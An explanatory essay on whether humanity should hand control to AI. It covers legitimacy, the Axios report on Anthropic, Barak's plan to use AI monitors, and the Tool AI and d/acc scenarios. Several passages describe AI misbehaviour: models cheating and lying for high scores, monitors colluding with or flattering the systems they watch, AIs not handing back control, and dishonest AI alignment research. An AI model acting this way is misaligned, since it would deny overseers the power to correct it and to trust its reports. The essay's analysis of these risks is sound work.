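Some people would oppose handing control to AIs even if it went well by every ordinary measure, with the AIs preventing wars and making everyone rich. They think humanity would lose the power to decide its own future, and that good government by AIs can't make up for that.

Teslo describes the people in such a world as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. Teslo knows of no satisfying account of how they would stay useful to one another once AI did all the work, and says, in remarks Zvi quotes, that AI is the first Silicon Valley technology whose stated goal is to reduce human agency.

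The remark about agency is too broad, since several AI executives say they want the opposite. It also covers both people's control over their own lives and their collective power over shared decisions. Someone living on a generous dividend in 2040 could travel, study or start a choir, and might control their own days better than an office worker does now. But if the AIs decided to close the town's harbour, neither this person nor their neighbours could stop them. Critics of handover mostly fear losing this collective power, which private comfort doesn't restore.

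### Why should humans have primacy?

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, argues that humans should keep control over events because they built society and civilisation. He made this argument in the October 2026 lecture on which he based his essay *The Silent Consensus*, according to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. In his view, AIs may join the conversation, but they must recognise that it is a "human conversation". He calls this attitude "human chauvinism" and finds it strange that Silicon Valley has abandoned it.

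Aristocrats once argued similarly that their families should run the country because they had built it up, and that newcomers could take part on the families' terms. Most people now reject that reasoning, because farm workers had interests too and had done much of the building. Ball can reply that human primacy excludes no human being. That reply works as long as AIs have no interests that matter morally, and nobody knows whether that is true or will stay true.

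An essay published by Forethought argues that without a handover to reflective AIs, the future could disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, because digital minds might have no rights at all. Among other things, it proposes giving AIs basic political rights. Giving each copy of an AI one vote would fail, because a company could start ten billion copies of a model overnight and outvote all eight billion people. AIs with votes would need a different rule, and whoever wrote it would decide whether humans stayed in charge.

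*Why I am not a successionist* offers people's partiality toward their own kind and families as a more modest basis for Ball's conclusion. Partiality is a better reason to refuse to be replaced than to rule over others, because loving their own children most gives parents no right to govern other people's children. So if AIs turned out to have interests, partiality could justify a human veto over anything that threatens humans, but hardly permanent authority over everything else.

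### What would Ball put in place of the silent consensus?

In the OpenAI essay, Ball says the technology industry has plenty of positive visions of flying cars, robots and fusion power, but he thinks it lacks one of institutions, meaning an account of how a society with such machines would work.

The Harvard Salient complains that he doesn't supply one either. By its account, his main remedy is to stop making the kinds of AI that could cause serious problems. Governments would regulate data use more and set clearer limits on what AI systems may do. They would also give up some liberal principles by restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and might nationalise the industry. Ball would rely on agreements and incentives because he fears that direct bans would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did to the drug trade. His positive vision is a person "expanded" by AI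 who can ask bolder questions.

The magazine says this amounts to a government-backed monopoly for a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, and asks who the expanded people would be if only a few had access. In an earlier interview with Wiblin, Ball himself worried about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion. His remedy could keep humans in charge of AI but leave most people with little say over those who control it.

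The Salient would build its vision on virtue, with AI that makes people freer and better. But citizens disagree about what virtue is, so this also leaves the institutional question open. Ball (2026) at least treats it as open in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, where he launched his team's blog by asking how to restructure free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. That is a research programme, and it doesn't yet give voters a proposal to support.

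### Would a vote make handover legitimate?

Teslo asks when most of humanity would consent to a handover and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after one. Amodei objects on grounds of legitimacy. In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says people should "never" trade legitimacy for efficiency or security, and he rejects government by AI for the same reason he rejects autocracy.

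People reject autocracy partly because autocrats tend to serve themselves, hear mostly flattery, and stay in office after they have failed. These practical objections wouldn't apply to a truly aligned AI, which wouldn't serve itself. The objection in principle would still apply, because people who have no say in how they are governed aren't governing themselves, even if they are governed well.

Amodei's "never" is harder to defend in matters of security. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament kept postponing one during the Second World War. Few people now think this made the government illegitimate. Parliament had to renew the postponement every year, and elections resumed in 1945. Democracies also let unelected judges overrule ministers and unelected central bankers set interest rates, under laws that a legislature can change. These examples suggest that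 a legitimate government can delegate a great deal, even over life and death, if people authorise the delegation and can reverse it.

A handover that voters approved and could reverse might therefore meet much of both objections. For example, a country could vote in 2040 to give AIs the final say over its missiles, and vote again every ten years on whether to continue. The public would then have had a say in the handover. Without the later votes, everyone under 48 in 2070 would be living under a decision they had been too young to vote on.

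The right to reverse a decision to give AIs control of missiles would be worth little unless the AIs gave the missiles back when told to. Voters would also need information that didn't come mainly from the AIs whose powers they were voting on, and some people would still have to know how to run the missile forces.

The ability to reverse the handover would also weaken one of the main reasons for it. AIs can make a promise between the United States and China credible only if neither country can switch them off when it wants to cheat. If American voters can take the missiles back in 2050, China can rely on the promise only until then. The two countries could require joint consent for any reversal, but then neither country's people could reverse the handover on their own, and Chinese citizens have no free national elections in which to give consent.

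So a vote could legitimise a limited handover inside one democracy better than it could legitimise Plan A's handover, which has to bind rivals. A vote would do least to legitimise Alexander's "God" version. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A majority that permanently gave up all future votes would be doing something similar, and would also be imposing it on the minority and on everyone not yet born.

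### What did Axios report about Anthropic?

On 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside the company. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, cites multiple sources who described the view as the belief that AI will one day be so capable that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the original story in stronger terms, reporting that some employees associated with Amodei had reached a consensus that humans will and should hand over authority safely, rather than fight to keep it.

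The sources were unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how many employees think this. One of Axios's examples was an old company slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi looked for statements by Amodei that supported the story, and the closest he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation, apparently the same one. He doubts the company had fully approved it and notes that Amodei wasn't the speaker.

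Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He pointed out that his essays call for democratic control of AI, and that one of them warns against AI companies usurping power. He said this warning plainly covers a company that seizes power and gives it to an AI. He added that he had never been afraid to argue for unpopular views, and would argue for this one if he held it. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

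The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, an AFP report, reports Amodei's denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AIs would become leaders, "ordering humans or other AI systems around". In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, people will want to "turn it over" to AI. Neither remark contradicts the denial outright, since the first is a prediction rather than a recommendation, and people could let an AI make medical decisions without letting it govern. But the remarks show that he expects people to give AIs fewer orders and take more orders from them, even if elected governments stay in place.

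According to Zvi, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also denied and disavowed what Ball calls the silent consensus. But Leike still hopes to delegate much of alignment research to AI. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he says the goal is a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". He thinks this is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly.

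Both men reject a decision handover, in which AIs govern, but a trust handover could still happen at their company. An AI that did most of the alignment research would help shape every later model, and people might be unable to tell if it was doing this dishonestly. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. In September, Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Amodei accepts that AI that builds AI may need limits, but hasn't said where he would set them.

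### Do Anthropic's rivals have a different plan?

Three days before the Axios story, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang wants technology that gives all humans more agency, and thinks the whole industry would have to take "meaningfully different actions" to achieve this. Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier in November that AI companies had a terrible sales pitch if curing cancer meant that people would "lose all agency and control and voice in the future".

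Altman's remark concerns what the public will accept, and Yeni Şafak says rivals were privately worried that talk of ceding control would increase the political backlash against AI. Amodei called the rivals' statements "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said these companies do nothing different in their products. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also said Anthropic automates tasks in much the same way as everyone else.

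If he is right about that, we can learn little from the public dispute about which company would keep humans in charge. They all say they want to, while selling agents that do more each year with less supervision. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has a method for doing so.

### Barak's plan to keep aligned AIs ahead

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, has one of the more concrete proposals. As Zvi summarises it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AIs, which would help them keep aligned systems more capable than misaligned ones. The aligned systems would use that lead to stop the misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world.

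Bank security works somewhat like this. A bank can't make everyone honest, but it can keep its guards and locks better than what thieves have. The plan can also tolerate a somewhat misaligned model, such as one that finds a loophole in a task, because monitors can catch it and developers can retrain it. The plan fails if the monitors are also misaligned and cover for the systems they watch.

Aligned AIs need more than a lead over misaligned ones to keep the world safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned AIs have a strength of 4, aligned ones have 8, and an AI becomes dangerous to the world at 32. If all AIs double in strength every year, the misaligned ones reach 32 in three years, even though the aligned ones are still twice as strong. The aligned AIs therefore have to raise the threshold at which an AI becomes dangerous, for example by fixing software and preparing vaccines.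 If they double the threshold every two years, the misaligned AIs take six years to reach it instead of three.

Slowing AI down would help. If AIs doubled in strength only every two years and defences kept improving at the same pace as before, the misaligned AIs would never catch up with the danger level. But slower AI would probably mean slower defensive work too. If defences then took four years to double, the misaligned AIs would reach the danger level after twelve years.

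Barak agrees that the world is not on course to succeed. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on his blog, Windows on Theory, he wrote that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a model misbehaves a tenth as often as its predecessor but people give it a hundred times as many important tasks, it causes ten times as many serious failures. According to Zvi, Barak's newer post says people would quickly lose control on the current path. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

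In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) gives a reason to doubt the other half of the plan, the supply of aligned AIs. He argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A monitor trained the same way might learn to write reports that its trainers like. Christiano thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

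The plan also assumes that careful developers can stay ahead while paying for monitoring that careless ones skip. Support for a cap has grown. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that when Amodei published his September essay on pacing the frontier, he also offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would follow.

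Agreeing on an actual limit is harder, and Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes several obstacles. Amodei says companies would need at least a waiver from competition law, because courts could otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, replies that any company can slow down without permission and that the leaders want the state to protect them from competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, asks why a few dominant firms should set the world's safety rules. A cap on American companies alone would also leave Chinese ones free to catch up.

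### Tools instead of agents

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published two scenarios in which people get much of what they want from AI without giving up control. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts. The forecasting site Metaculus opened questions on the milestones in each scenario.

In the Tool AI pathway, companies build powerful systems with limited agency that assist people and don't act on their own. A tool might predict how ten thousand molecules behave, while a chemist decides what to look for, which molecules to make and when to stop. Humans stay in charge because no system pursues a goal over time. Public funds would own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens, who would still have an income if they lost their wages.

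Competition is the main difficulty. A laboratory where a chemist approves every experiment an AI tool proposes might run ten a day. A rival that connects the same tool to a robot and lets the tool choose each experiment might run a thousand. The rival needs only a little extra software to turn the tool into an agent. To prevent this, governments would have to hold every laboratory to the same rule, and inspectors would have to tell whether a person was really choosing the experiments or just clicking "approve".

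The pathway has also become harder to follow since 2025. NPR notes that coding agents have already changed how many software engineers work, so governments would now have to take away products that people depend on. Limits on agency also don't determine who benefits, because a tool with no goals can still help a few people dominate everyone else by designing weapons for its owner.

Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. This surprised one reader, because only one of 39 Effective Altruism Forum users had voted to ban AI agents in a survey whose question implied a permanent ban. One of the two interviewers replied that experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would keep options open and let people build AGI later, when they were better prepared. The pathway is therefore best understood as a way to delay AGI,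 and it doesn't explain how humans would stay in charge of a superintelligence.

### Stronger defences and wider control

The other pathway, to which Vitalik Buterin contributed, is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. People would speed up the development of technologies that protect them and help them coordinate, and spread these among many communities so that no single company, government or AI could control everything.

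The scenario's best feature is that some of its defences pay for themselves. A town's solar panels and batteries earn money by trading electricity with the national grid. If the grid fails or is attacked, the town disconnects and still has power. The town has a reason to buy this equipment even without a treaty or any special concern about AI. Other measures look less profitable. One reader commenting on the scenario said that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power, and that container farms with artificial light are very inefficient. The scenario acknowledges that rich communities would protect themselves better than poor ones.

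Defenders have to protect almost every target, while an attacker can choose where to strike. If a country has 10,000 waterworks and secures 99% of them, a hundred are still open to attack. Decentralisation limits the damage, since only a hundred towns would lose their water. It helps much less against an engineered virus, which spreads from the first town it reaches.

d/acc assumes that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. It also assumes that local control survives economic competition, which is doubtful if larger organisations can run better AIs. A town might own its power supply and still leave every important decision to the model that runs it. So d/acc could make a takeover harder and buy time for other plans, but it would do little to stop people from gradually handing over their decisions.

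### Is the only alternative not to build it?

Zvi concludes that every alternative to handover he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but they have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope wiser AIs will help them work something out. He praises Barak's post but thinks it illustrates the problem, since it amounts to gradually improving current methods, with a limit on progress that nobody knows how to impose.

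His reasoning is strong where there is intense competition. To keep humans in charge of much more capable AIs, everyone would have to accept slower and worse decisions permanently, while anyone who defected would get ahead. Compliance with a rule requiring human control would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether an official who signs an AI's proposal has understood it.

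If he is right, Dean Ball's position is difficult to hold. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark argued for banning superintelligence until scientists and the public back it, and Ball argued against the ban. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge and superintelligence to stay legal has to explain what would keep the AIs' owners from giving up control, and the incentives Ball relies on may be too weak to do that.

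One answer to Zvi is that competence doesn't automatically bring authority. A patient who knows nothing about surgery still decides whether to have the operation. But the patient can ask another surgeon, has time to think, and isn't competing with patients who immediately agree to everything. People would have to create similar conditions for superintelligence, with independent AI advisers and agreements between rivals to wait for one another. The analogy shows that human control is possible in principle, but not that it would last.

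Zvi requires the alternatives to a halt to be stable but doesn't hold the halt he favours to the same standard. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to break a halt, and better algorithms and cheaper chips would make it harder to enforce every year. Neither course is stable forever, so it makes more sense to ask how long each could last and what people could do in that time. Barak's monitoring, limits on agents and better defences might together keep humans in charge for ten years if AIs stay at about the level of human experts, even if none of these measures would work on a superintelligence.

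Alexander's defence of Plan A is similar. In Astral Codex Ten, he presents the plan as the minimum that other proposals should match, and tells readers to ask their advocates where those proposals end up and whether that is as good. The challenge applies to Zvi as well, because anyone proposing a halt needs to explain what happens when it ends. But the two sides also share a reliance on delay. Barak needs a cap, Tool AI needs a limit on agents that binds every competitor, and Plan A needs a ceiling that holds for years. Each would keep humans in charge by delaying superintelligence, and Zvi would delay it for longer.
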